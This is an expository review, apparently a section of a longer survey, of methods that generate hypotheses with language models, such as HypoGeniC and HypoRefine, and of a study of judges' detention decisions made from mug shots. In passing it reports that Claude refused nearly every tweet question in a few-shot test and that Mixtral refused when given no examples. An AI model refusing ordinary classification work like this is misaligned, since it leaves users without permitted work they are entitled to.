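| RoBERTa, 200 examples | 100 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
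| RoBERTa, 1,000 examples | 100 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2, 200 examples | 100 | 88.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama 2, 1,000 examples | 100 | 92.3 | 60.0 | 51.3 |

All three models found the shoe rule, but Mixtral scored only 98% because it sometimes ignored the rule and picked another colour for "variety".

### How large were the gains?

The gain on tweets is inflated because Claude's safety training made it refuse nearly every tweet question in the few-shot test, leaving it with a score of 0.3%. Without Claude, the average gain is 6.5 points, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with HypoGeniC than without it. Mixtral also refused, but only when it had no examples, which inflates HypoGeniC's 30.6-point gain over prompting without examples.

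The gains on headlines may be due to chance. With 300 test items, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points at the 95% level, and none of the three headline gains is larger than that. By Zhou and colleagues' own figures, Mixtral's 5-point gain has a standard error of about 4 points and a p-value of about 0.2, though they report it as significant at the 90% level. The gains for Claude and Mixtral on reviews and tweets are significant at the 95% level.

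Luck also inflates the HypoGeniC figures in the table, as it does the score of the top-ranked of 60 predicates, because each figure is the best result across two bank sizes, four ways of predicting and different numbers of training examples. Another of the team's tables allows a fairer comparison because it always uses the best single hypothesis and 200 training examples, although it still reports the better of the two bank sizes. There, the average gain is 7.9 points on reviews and about 2.5 on tweets (leaving out Claude), and the gain on shoes is unchanged. On headlines, HypoGeniC is 0.4 points worse than few-shot prompting.

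Few-shot prompting also used only three labelled examples, while HypoGeniC could learn from 200. The fine-tuned classifiers are a better match because they could also train on 200 examples. With that many, both were at chance on headlines and tweets, and HypoGeniC beat them by 11 to 13 points on average. With 1,000 examples, RoBERTa reached 60% on headlines and 62% on tweets, about the same as HypoGeniC's averages of 61.8% and 61.9%. So HypoGeniC reached similar accuracy with fewer examples, which is useful to a researcher with a few hundred case notes.

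The fine-tuned models did much better than HypoGeniC at detecting fake reviews. HypoGeniC's best result, 75.3%, was 13 percentage points below that of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same number of examples. Zhou and colleagues suspect that individual words reveal which reviews are fake, and that fine-tuned models learn such clues more easily than language models can state them in a hypothesis.

### Did revising the bank help?

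The team also ran HypoGeniC without the revision stage. In this version, the model wrote hypotheses once, and the program used the one that did best on the training examples. The full algorithm scored 5.8 points higher on reviews, 8.1 on headlines and 7.0 on tweets.

Much of this gain comes from GPT-3.5, which scored only 44% on headlines and 45% on tweets without revision, probably because the examples did not fit into its prompt. Claude and Mixtral gained an average of 2.3 points on headlines and 2.5 on tweets. When the full algorithm also had to predict from its single best hypothesis, those two models did no better on average than without revision, though the runs may not match in every setting. The 2024 evidence that revision produces a better top hypothesis is therefore weak. Revision may help more by supplying several hypotheses that cover different cases.

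### Moving hypotheses to another model and another dataset

A good hypothesis should be useful to someone other than its author. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having one model write the hypotheses and another make the predictions. These are the results on fake reviews, using the best single hypothesis:

| Hypotheses written by | Claude 2.1 predicts | Mixtral predicts | GPT-3.5 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
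| Claude 2.1 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Mixtral | 69.7% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.3% | 62.0% | 57.3% |

The hypotheses transfer between models. GPT-3.5, the worst predictor, wrote the hypotheses that worked best for Claude. But accuracy depended far more on which model made the predictions than on which model wrote the hypotheses. Averaged over writers, accuracy ranged from 58% with GPT-3.5 predicting to 71% with Claude. Averaged over predictors, it ranged only from 63% to 65%. Accuracy in this test therefore reflects the model that applies the hypotheses more than the hypotheses themselves.

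The team then tested on out-of-distribution data, a second set of hotel reviews from four cities and different websites. With 200 training examples, fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 84.0% to 73.0% and fine-tuned Llama 2 from 88.7% to 78.7%. HypoGeniC with Claude scored 74.7%, above RoBERTa but below Llama 2. With 1,000 training examples, both fine-tuned models beat HypoGeniC, with RoBERTa at 79.7% and Llama 2 at 88.7%.

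Zhou and colleagues report that HypoGeniC's accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points on the new reviews. Compared with the higher figures in their main table, it fell by 1.3 points. In both comparisons, it held up much better than the classifiers trained on 200 examples.

The one-step choice was the exception, losing between 1.7 and 8.3 points on the new reviews with all three models, while the best single hypothesis gained 3 to 4. On the original reviews, it had been the best way of predicting for Claude and Mixtral, though not for GPT-3.5. The one-step prompt includes reviews from the old dataset, which apparently made predictions on the new reviews worse.

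### What accuracy shows about a hypothesis

If a model reads "genuine reviews mention the purpose of the trip" and correctly labels a review that mentions no purpose, it may have relied on its general knowledge of how people write rather than on the hypothesis. Accuracy can also be too low for a good hypothesis if the model ignores it, as Mixtral did with the shoe rule.

One way to separate the two is to have the same model make predictions with hypotheses it wrote without seeing any data, which reflect only the model's prior. In HypoBench, Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with four later models on seven real tasks, including the three from 2024. The test data came from different sources than the training data.

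| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 (72B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | DeepSeek-R1 distilled (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, no hypotheses | 65.7 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 66.9 |
| Hypotheses written without data | 62.4 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Hypotheses from one prompt of examples | 66.1 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 61.6 |
| Refinement loop of Qiu and colleagues | 66.0 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 63.6 |
| HypoGeniC | 71.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 | 70.0 |

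HypoGeniC's hypotheses beat those written without data by 7 to 14 points. The same model makes the predictions in both cases, so this gain must come from the data. HypoGeniC also beat a single prompt of examples by 3 to 8 points and the refinement loop by 2 to 7. That is better evidence for revising a bank than the 2024 experiment gave, although the standard errors are typically 2 to 4 points. With Llama, few-shot prompting without hypotheses did just as well.

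Another measure in the 2024 experiment is much less informative. Zhou and colleagues calculated how often at least one hypothesis in the bank would have given the right answer, and got 88.6% on reviews, 84.1% on headlines and 88.0% on tweets. They take this as a sign of high-quality hypotheses, but with two possible answers, three independent random guesses would include the right one 87.5% of the time, because all three would be wrong only one time in eight.

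A bank's accuracy is also weak evidence that each hypothesis in it is true. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) replaced their system's usual statistical test with a rule close to HypoGeniC's, accepting any hypothesis that predicted more than 60% of outcomes correctly. Accuracy on new data fell only from 65.2% to 62.7% on headlines and from 85.1% to 80.3% on reviews, but the number of hypotheses that were statistically significant on held-out data fell from 18 to 5 for headlines and from 16 to 5 for reviews.

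Zhou and colleagues also compared their hypotheses with published research. Of the 26 findings they list, 12 match earlier studies, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives. They call the other 14 new because a literature search did not turn them up. Two of these are that genuine reviews mention special occasions such as weddings, and that humorous headlines get more clicks. They did not test these findings individually on held-out data, so the 14 are suggestions for further study. The 12 matches may partly reflect the models' training data, since the earlier studies were public.

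A hypothesis written as a sentence can make distinctions that a word count can't. An earlier study had found that the word "future" was more common in fake reviews, but one of HypoGeniC's new hypotheses linked future travel plans to genuine reviews. Both could be true, because "future" also appears in complaints about never staying at the hotel again.

### Later versions and newer models

ChicagoHAI's released software, *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, can now predict from several hypotheses at once, though by default it still uses only the best one. The main addition is HypoRefine, a method from *Literature Meets Data* (2024) that combines the data with published findings.

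Newer models predict better on their own than older ones did, which makes it harder for hypotheses to help. Sengupta and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, write HypoGeniC's hypotheses and GPT-4o make the predictions. On fake reviews, this scored 76.0%, compared with 64.8% for few-shot prompting. On tweets, it scored 60.3%, compared with 58.6%. But on headlines, HypoGeniC scored 63.2%, while GPT-4o scored 68.2% with no examples or hypotheses. On detecting stress in Reddit posts, HypoGeniC scored 64.2% and few-shot prompting scored 73.4%.

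A likely reason is that the instructions restricted GPT-4o to three hypotheses from the bank, which kept it from using its other knowledge of headlines. Sengupta and colleagues also had less reason to tune HypoGeniC, because it competed with the system they were presenting.

They also tested the idea behind the pool of wrong examples, again in their own system. In one version, the model wrote hypotheses from examples that the current bank got wrong, and in the other, from five examples chosen at random. The wrong examples improved results quickly but stopped helping after 10 to 15 rounds, while the random examples kept improving them. Random examples finished ahead, with 65.2% to 63.4% on headlines and 85.1% to 78.2% on reviews.

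Sengupta and colleagues explain that, as the bank grows, more of the examples it still predicts wrongly are ones its hypotheses already cover, so they contain little that is new. Noise probably adds to the problem. A headline may win because of its picture, which the dataset leaves out, and a true hypothesis about wording will then lead to a wrong prediction for that pair. Such cases collect in the pool of wrongly predicted examples, and the model has to find a pattern in them even if there is none.

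## 2024 onwards: combining published findings with data

HypoGeniC learns from labelled examples and does not use published research, although psychologists have studied lying and persuasion for decades. Other systems generate hypotheses from text without using recorded outcomes. In 2024, a University of Chicago group that included some of HypoGeniC's developers tried to combine the two approaches.

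### Hypotheses from text alone

Researchers were searching the literature for hypotheses long before language models. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical articles that nobody had connected. One set described what fish oil does to the blood, and the other described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) describes later programs that automated this search by looking for terms that link two separate sets of articles.

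In *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery* (2023), Yang, Du and colleagues had a language model attempt something similar for social science, using ordinary web pages. A PhD student collected 50 papers published after January 2023 and identified the background, inspirations and main hypothesis of each. In one paper, the hypothesis was that shoppers are more likely to pay by facial recognition if the customers ahead of them do. The background was the spread of this technology, and the inspiration was the herding effect, people's tendency to copy others. The student then found web pages on the same subjects, such as news stories about the technology and Wikipedia's description of herding.

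The system, MOOSE, receives only the web pages. GPT-3.5 picks a background from them, chooses page titles that look useful, extracts inspirations from those pages and writes a hypothesis. Further prompts have the model criticise the hypothesis's realism, novelty and clarity, then rewrite it up to four times. The criticism also goes back to the step that chose the titles, to improve the choice. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it can't have included the 50 papers.

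Three social science PhD students rated 400 hypotheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Compared with a single prompt, the full system raised novelty from 2.28 to 3.20 and helpfulness from 2.63 to 3.37. The score for "validness", meaning how well a hypothesis reflects reality, rose only from 3.58 to 3.75. One hypothesis, that people in collectivist cultures engage in more conspicuous consumption than people in individualistic ones, scored 4.0 for novelty and 3.3 for validness.

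Nobody tested these hypotheses, so validness here is a matter of opinion and is unrelated to the V calculated in earlier sections. GPT-4 also rated the hypotheses, and its scores show that such opinions can be unreliable. It gave the 50 published hypotheses 3.70 for validness and the single-prompt hypotheses 3.95, although many of the latter only rephrased the web pages. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives higher scores to ideas it has often seen in its training data. When they picked backgrounds and inspirations at random, GPT-4 rated the resulting hypotheses about as highly as those based on GPT-3.5's picks.

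Experts also struggle to agree. *LitPivot* (2026) tests a tool for developing research ideas from the literature. Two experts judged only whether each idea was well grounded in published work. Their agreement was 0.39 at first, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.80 after three rounds of discussion that took about 140 minutes.

### What papers and examples each lack

*Literature Meets Data* argues that published findings and data make up for each other's weaknesses. A system that reads only papers needs good papers to exist, and its hypotheses may not fit new data. For instance, a published finding about fake reviews by paid writers may not hold for reviews written by software. A system that reads only examples can learn rules that hold only for those examples. HypoGeniC's training reviews were all of Chicago hotels, so some of its hypotheses might be true only of Chicago.

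The two sources produced different hypotheses about fake reviews. Based on papers, the model hypothesized that fake reviews use words like "I" and "my" more often. HypoGeniC, which worked from examples, generated the hypothesis that genuine reviews refer to the writer's earlier stays with the same hotel brand or at similar hotels.

### HypoRefine: alternating between papers and examples

The team searched by hand for up to ten papers on each subject. Full papers were too long for the model and contained technical details that might distract it, so a language model first summarised each paper with a focus on one question, such as what helps people decide whether a review is genuine. For the literature-only method, the model then wrote 20 hypotheses from the summaries.

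GPT-4o mini's versions were often too brief to apply, so for three of the subjects the team had it add concrete examples from its own knowledge. The "literature-only" hypotheses for those subjects therefore draw partly on the model's prior knowledge.

HypoRefine adds the summaries to HypoGeniC. The model reads them along with the first ten labelled examples when it writes the initial bank. Later, whenever HypoGeniC writes new hypotheses from its pool of wrongly predicted examples, the model rewrites them six times:

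Hᵢ = R(Hᵢ₋₁, W) when i is odd
Hᵢ = R(Hᵢ₋₁, S) when i is even

Here H₀ is the set of new hypotheses, W is the pool of wrongly predicted examples, S is the set of paper summaries and R is the rewriting step. The team describes this as a data agent and a literature agent taking turns, but both are the same model with different prompts. Each prompt allows the model to change a hypothesis's topic entirely. HypoGeniC's usual score then determines which rewritten hypotheses enter the bank.

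In one case, the papers and the example reviews both suggested that genuine reviews give a balanced view. HypoRefine's version of this hypothesis is easier to apply because it includes sample phrases, such as "The location was fantastic, but the air conditioning was broken" for a genuine review and "This is the best hotel ever!" for a fake one. HypoRefine also added that extreme reviews may be an attempt to manipulate readers, which no one can check by reading a single review.

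### Union: keeping the two banks apart

HypoRefine uses HypoGeniC's score, which rewards accuracy on the training data. As a result, a hypothesis that fits the training examples unusually closely can replace a published finding that holds widely but predicts those examples only moderately well. This defeats the purpose of including the papers, which is to prevent that kind of overfitting.

The Union method builds two separate banks of hypotheses, one from the literature and one from HypoGeniC or HypoRefine. A language model compares every pair of hypotheses within a bank and marks a pair as redundant if one implies the other. The program then goes through each bank in descending order of training accuracy and drops any hypothesis that is redundant with one it has already kept. The final bank of 20 contains the ten most accurate hypotheses from the data bank and ten chosen at random from the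 literature bank, so published findings are included even if they fit the training examples poorly.

### Five tests on unfamiliar data

The team trained on one source of data and tested on another, because the papers were supposed to help hypotheses carry over to new settings. There were five datasets:

- **Fake reviews.** Training used the Chicago hotel reviews, and testing used 640 reviews from four cities and other websites.
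- **AI-written stories (two datasets).** People and a language model wrote stories from the same prompts. One dataset trained on stories by Llama 3.1 and tested on stories by GPT-4o mini, and the other did the reverse.
- **Persuasion.** The task was to pick the more persuasive of two short texts. Training texts came from sources such as election debates and clickbait, and test texts came from a collection of propaganda.
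- **Stress.** The task was to tell whether the writer of a Reddit post was stressed. Training posts came from forums on anxiety, trauma and domestic violence, and test posts came from forums on relationships and homelessness.

GPT-4o mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 each wrote hypotheses and used the whole bank at once to make predictions. The table shows their accuracy on the out-of-distribution data.

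| Test data and model | Few-shot | Literature only | HypoGeniC | HypoRefine | Union with HypoGeniC | Union with HypoRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT | 65.6 | 59.2 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 77.2 |
| Reviews, Llama | 68.6 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| GPT's stories, GPT | 51.1 | 49.0 | 81.7 | 55.3 | 83.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT's stories, Llama | 70.5 | 50.0 | 78.7 | 67.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
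| Llama's stories, GPT | 64.2 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama's stories, Llama | 76.0 | 49.7 | 78.0 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 65.7 |
| Persuasion, GPT | 83.6 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Persuasion, Llama | 86.8 | 80.6 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| Stress, GPT | 75.0 | 67.7 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Stress, Llama | 69.4 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| **Average** | 71.1 | 61.9 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 78.6 | 73.2 |

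Hypotheses from papers alone predicted worse than few-shot prompting in all ten rows, and worse than the model with no examples or hypotheses in six. Hypotheses that the models wrote from only a task description averaged 63.9%, two points higher than those from papers. For these tasks, the paper summaries evidently added little to what the models had already learned in training.

### How much did the papers add to the data?

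The team reports that combining literature and data beat few-shot prompting by 8.97 points on average, literature alone by 15.75 and HypoGeniC by 3.37. The first two gains are large, but the gain over HypoGeniC, which measures what the literature adds to data, is small.

The comparison is also too generous to the combined methods. In each row, the team compared HypoGeniC with whichever of the three combined methods scored highest on the test data, but a researcher with a new dataset doesn't know in advance which will score highest. Averaged over all rows, Union with HypoGeniC gains 1.9 points over HypoGeniC alone, while HypoRefine loses 3.1 and Union with HypoRefine loses 3.5.

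Even the best-of-three gains range from 0.32 to 11.66 points. Two rows, reviews with Llama (11.66) and persuasion with GPT-4o mini (7.68), account for more than half of the total, and the other eight average 1.8. On stories written by Llama, the gain is about 0.7 points with either model, or two stories in 300. The two rows with large gains are also the only ones where HypoGeniC did worse than few-shot prompting, so published findings may help most when the data-driven hypotheses are poor.

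On reviews, persuasion and stress, HypoRefine beat HypoGeniC in five of six comparisons, by 3.9 points on average over all six. On AI-written stories, it scored 13.6 points lower on average. The team suggests that papers on detecting AI text contain little about features a reader could recognise, so rewriting good hypotheses to agree with those papers made the hypotheses worse. Union with HypoGeniC avoids this because it leaves the data-driven hypotheses unchanged.

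That explanation doesn't hold for every model. With a much smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters), HypoRefine did better than HypoGeniC on both sets of stories. It gained an average of 2.7 points across the five tasks, whereas Union with HypoGeniC lost 0.4.

Rewording the prompts also changed which method won. The team tried three sets of paraphrased prompts and calls its methods robust because average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. But with GPT-4o mini, the accuracy of Union with HypoGeniC on GPT's stories fell from 83% to 49% under two of the three rewordings. On Llama's stories, one rewording raised HypoRefine from 63% to 83% and lowered Union with HypoGeniC from 69% to 61%. Changes this large make average gains of 1.9 or 3.4 points hard to interpret. The team ran everything with five random seeds, but the seeds varied the predictions, so they show little about how much a newly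 written set of hypotheses would differ.

The team also had each model make predictions with the other's best hypotheses. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points in 9 of 20 comparisons, and by 24 points in the worst case.

### Do the hypotheses help people?

The team then tested whether the hypotheses help people make the same judgments. They recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned half to a control group. Each person judged 14 texts and earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct answer. The control group had no help. The other group read three hypotheses before judging and marked which ones they used for each text.

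The team chose the hypotheses from the bank produced by Union with HypoRefine, based on how much removing each one reduced the model's accuracy and on their own judgment. The three hypotheses for hotel reviews were that genuine reviews mention both good and bad points, give specific dates or circumstances, and describe the hotel in sensory detail. The three for stories were that AI-written stories have more elaborate description, fewer grammar and punctuation mistakes, and a more formal tone.

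With the hypotheses, participants' accuracy at spotting AI-written stories rose from 58.86% to 73.05% (p = 0.01), and their accuracy at spotting fake reviews rose from 57.14% to 64.58% (p = 0.04). They used at least one hypothesis for more than 90% of the texts, and all of them said that the hypotheses helped.

These are sizeable gains, but the groups were small, and the team left out people who took too long or failed attention checks. This reduced the control group from 30 to 25 and the assisted group from 30 to 22. Five people in the assisted group failed the attention checks, compared with one in the control group, so the people left in the assisted group may have been more careful on average. (These counts fit the story scores. The review score of 64.58% is 217 correct answers out of 336, which implies 24 assisted participants.)

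The study also had no group that received hypotheses from data alone or from papers alone, so it is evidence that people can use generated hypotheses, but not that combining the two sources made them more useful. The team acknowledges that the study was too small to distinguish HypoRefine from HypoGeniC. A third group that read three sensible tips written by a person would also have helped, because any advice might make people read more closely.

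In a second study, 30 people with graduate degrees in social science rated hypotheses about fake reviews on a scale of 1 to 5. The study compared the method with NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents, and HyperWrite, a commercial writing assistant with a hypothesis generator. The team picked five representative hypotheses from each system.

| System | Clarity | Novelty | Plausibility |
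|---|---|---|---|
| HypoRefine | 4.22 | 2.85 | 4.21 |
| NotebookLM | 3.71 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| HyperWrite | 3.08 | 2.15 | 3.32 |

HypoRefine's hypotheses were clearer and more plausible than the others (p < 0.001). NotebookLM scored slightly higher on novelty, but the difference could be due to chance. The raters found little that was new in any of the hypotheses, on a scale where 2 means "minimally novel" and 3 means "moderately novel". NotebookLM's hypotheses were also poor predictors, with 53% accuracy on the new reviews using GPT-4o mini. The team points out that novelty is easier to achieve when a hypothesis doesn't have to be plausible.

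A third study asked whether papers and data yield different hypotheses. Ten people per task compared pairs of one literature-based and one data-driven hypothesis. By majority vote, the second hypothesis added meaningful new information in 84% of the pairs about reviews and 80% of those about stories. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the sources than it looks, because the team had already removed duplicates within each source and didn't test pairs from the same source, which might well have scored as high.

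### Later systems that claim to use both

Several later papers also mention both literature and data, but their systems use data in different ways, and some don't use it at all. In *Augmenting Research Ideation with Data*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had language models propose studies of climate negotiations. They assembled 22 datasets, including countries' speeches, emissions and attendance at climate conferences. GPT-4o generated ideas from published papers and a one- or two-sentence description of each dataset, without seeing the data. The team withheld the data to stop the model from finding a pattern and then presenting it as a hypothesis.

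The system used the data only to choose among ideas. GPT-4o decided whether an idea could be tested with the datasets, wrote Python code to run the test, and summarised the result for a second model, which picked the best ideas. One idea was that small island states emphasise adapting to climate change more than other countries do. The scores were 0.885 for members of their alliance and 0.874 for other countries, and GPT-4o's summary included the caveat that a significance test was still needed.

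People with social science training compared ideas in pairs. They judged ideas written with dataset descriptions more feasible in 46.5% of comparisons and less feasible in 26.4%, with the rest tied (p < 0.01). The two kinds of ideas were nearly equal on overall quality, at 43.4% and 41.9%. Choosing ideas with the data tests significantly improved feasibility and the expected chance of success. According to the abstract, it also raised overall quality by 7 points, but the p-value for that gain is 0.29.

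In a further study, 23 students and researchers proposed their own ideas, once with access to the system's ideas and once with only the internet. Judges preferred the ideas proposed with the system's help in 39% of comparisons and those proposed without it in 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

This system uses data only to filter hypotheses that came from papers and the model prior, so it couldn't have found the legroom complaints in a set of reviews. The filtering also means that a researcher who tests a chosen idea on the same datasets is no longer using fresh data.

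*The Denario project* (2025) describes a system that generates ideas less directly from data. One agent writes a research idea from an input text, and a second agent, named "idea_hater", criticises it over several rounds. The ideas are meant to suit the available data, but they come from the input text and the critic's comments.

*MAIL* (Babaei, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a chemistry system that, like MOOSE, uses published literature but no observational data. Given a research question and a short survey, GPT-4o searches three databases for papers from before 2015, writes a hypothesis, and criticises it. It repeats the process with papers from 2015 to 2020, and again with papers from 2021 to 2023. The only feedback is the model's criticism of its own hypothesis, with no experimental results.

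The researchers tested MAIL on 51 papers published after GPT-4o's training data ended, scoring how closely its hypotheses matched the papers' own. MAIL's average score for matching the main idea was 17% higher than that of MOOSE-Chem, the chemistry version of MOOSE. Retrieving five papers per search worked best, and retrieving ten did barely better than retrieving one. In a blind comparison, one chemist gave MAIL's hypotheses 10.80 points out of 14 and MOOSE-Chem's 10.32. The matching test measures whether a system can reconstruct an idea that chemists later published, which is stronger evidence than a novelty rating, but a correct hypothesis that nobody has published gets no credit.

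Other recent work also uses only the literature. *HypER* (2025) describes training a model to follow chains of related papers before it writes a hypothesis. *FIG-MAC* (2026) points out that such systems depend on which papers the search returns, so a biased search limits how novel, valid and varied their hypotheses can be.

Some systems that read no papers now outperform HypoGeniC, the method that HypoRefine was built to improve. Sengupta and colleagues report that their system predicts outcomes 7 to 17 points better on average than earlier methods. It still draws on published knowledge indirectly, because its proposer starts from what the model learned in training, which included scientific papers. Sengupta and colleagues didn't compare it with HypoRefine or try adding paper summaries, so it isn't known whether papers would still help a stronger data-driven method.

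## 2024 onwards: letting a trained predictor choose the examples

HypoGeniC chooses the examples it learns from by comparing its own predictions with recorded outcomes. But recorded outcomes are noisy. For example, a judge may jail one defendant and release another who is very similar. An alternative is to train an ordinary predictor first and choose examples by its predictions instead. The predictor doesn't need to be interpretable. It is used to select or help build examples that differ in features associated with the outcome, and a person or a language model then describes the difference.

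The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues used RoBERTa in a minor role, to select texts for its prompts. Two later studies by economists made the trained predictor central to the method.

### Score, contrast, name, evaluate

In their 2026 lecture, Dell and Rambachan divide hypothesis generation into four stages: scoring each item, contrasting items with high and low scores, naming the features that distinguish them, and evaluating those features on fresh data.

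The simplest score is the outcome itself, as in D5, where the two collections of texts are the contrast. With a trained predictor, the score is

r(x) = Ê[y | x]

which is the predictor's estimate of the average outcome for items like x. If the outcome is 1 when a judge jails a defendant and 0 otherwise, r(x) is the estimated chance of jail. This score leaves out the part of the outcome that nothing in x can explain. It also works for items that never existed, such as an altered photograph. But training a predictor takes many items with recorded outcomes. If these are scarce, an analyst can start from a general-purpose numerical representation of the texts, as the sparse autoencoder methods do.

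The two studies made different choices at each stage:

| Stage | Mug shots | Child-protection notes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Predicted chance that a judge jails the defendant | Predicted chance that the agency opens a case |
| Contrast | One face, altered to raise or lower the prediction | Real notes with high and low predictions, from cases with similar recorded risk |
| Name | Paid study participants | A language model |
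| Evaluate | New ratings of real photographs, compared with judges' decisions | Accuracy of the named themes on held-out notes |

Dell and Rambachan say there has been little systematic comparison of these choices, so it isn't known which ones produce better hypotheses.

### Predicting judges' decisions from mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan studied pretrial hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime.

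They trained their models on 22,696 arrests and reported results on another 9,604. They locked away 19,009 more until a journal had accepted the paper, because researchers who try many models on the same held-out data end up favouring those that happen to suit it. The main findings were similar on the locked data.

The judges jailed 23.3% of the defendants. One model predicted their decisions from the charge, prior record, age and gender, and a neural network predicted them from the photograph alone. Ludwig and Mullainathan measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailed defendant has a higher predicted probability of jail than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two models together reached 0.780, and the photograph alone reached 0.625. By this measure, the photograph accounts for (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.780 − 0.5), or about 45%, of what was predictable.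 By R², the share of variation explained, it accounts for about a quarter.

The network predicts how judges behave, so a high score doesn't mean a defendant is dangerous. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest.

Gender, age, race, skin tone and ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness together explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, in case people recognised something they couldn't describe. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time and explained almost none of the remaining variation, so most of it was still unexplained.

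### Altering a face to change the prediction

Ludwig and Mullainathan built pairs of images for people to compare, using a method they call morphing. Each pair shows the same face twice, changed as far as possible only in ways that affect the prediction. The relevant differences would be harder to spot in real photographs with high and low predictions, because any two real faces differ in age, hair, lighting and much else, nearly all of it irrelevant.

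In principle, morphing is a single calculation:

x′ = x + η∇r(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, ∇r(x) is the direction of change that raises the prediction fastest, and η is the step size. In practice, this produces an image that no longer looks like a face, because almost no combination of pixels looks like one.

The solution was a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns a list of numbers z into an image g(z), while the other tries to tell these images from real mug shots. As both improve, the images become realistic. The program then changes z instead of the pixels:

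z′ = z + η∇r(g(z))

The altered face is g(z′). Every step now gives a plausible mug shot, but morphing can only reveal features that the generating network has learned to produce.

Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried the procedure on age, a feature that everyone can name. They morphed faces with a predictor of age, and participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs. Participants also described what differed, and 81.5% of their descriptions were about age or hair colour.

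Morphing also works on other kinds of data. Dell and Rambachan describe a 2026 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and others predicted sudden cardiac death from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, morphed the recordings and found a new warning sign. The study's generative model could convert a real recording into z, so the researchers could start from an actual patient's heartbeat, whereas the mug-shot study started from invented faces.

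### Well-groomed and heavy-faced

To find out what drove the detention predictions, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed 54 participants 50 pairs of morphed faces each. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail was 13% for one version of the face and 41% for the other. Participants guessed which version had the higher prediction, were told the answer, and earned money for correct guesses. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs.

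That is far higher than the 51.4% for real photographs, but the tasks differ. For a real pair, the right answer is a judge's noisy decision, and even the network would pick the jailed defendant from a random pair only 62.5% of the time.

The participants then described the differences in their own words. Research assistants who didn't know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants had mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked.

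People, not a language model, named the features in this study. Ludwig and Mullainathan didn't name any themselves, because researchers may see their own ideas in such images, as people do in ink blots. A feature is more likely to be in the images when many strangers name it independently. But people can't name a concept they don't yet have.

To find another feature, the researchers needed pairs of faces that differed in the prediction but not in grooming. They trained a new predictor on jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that neither could help it predict. Another 52 participants looked at faces morphed with this predictor, and around 22% of their comments described a wide or full face. The researchers call this feature "heavy-faced".

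Separate raters then scored real mug shots for both features on a nine-point scale. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

The evidence is stronger for heavy-facedness than for grooming. When Ludwig and Mullainathan held all the other measured features constant, the relationship between heavy-facedness and judges' decisions hardly changed. The relationship for grooming halved and was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05), so part of what raters call "well-groomed" may be something psychologists had already measured, such as looking competent.

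Noise in the ratings, by contrast, probably makes the measured gap for grooming, 5.5 points, smaller than the true gap. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings for each photograph in the 9,604 cases, which by the standard formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

To check whether insiders already knew about these features, Ludwig and Mullainathan questioned 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, they mentioned no aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a full face. The staff predicted judges' decisions about as well as the network did. Combining their guesses with the network's predictions doubled the variation explained, which suggests that the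 two sets of predictions drew on different information.

None of this proves that appearance influences judges. In a further experiment, participants acting as judges saw criminal records alongside mug shots that the researchers had randomly morphed. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the morphing was random, appearance must have affected these decisions, but the participants were not judges and the cases were hypothetical.

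### Completeness: how much of the signal has a name?

Validity concerns one hypothesis at a time. A researcher who has found two features also wants to know how much remains to be found, as the LessWrong commenter did about the 2022 system. Dell and Rambachan's measure for this is completeness, which economists first used to compare their theories with machine learning:

C(Ĥ) = [perf(Ĥ) − perf(naive)] / [perf(B) − perf(naive)]

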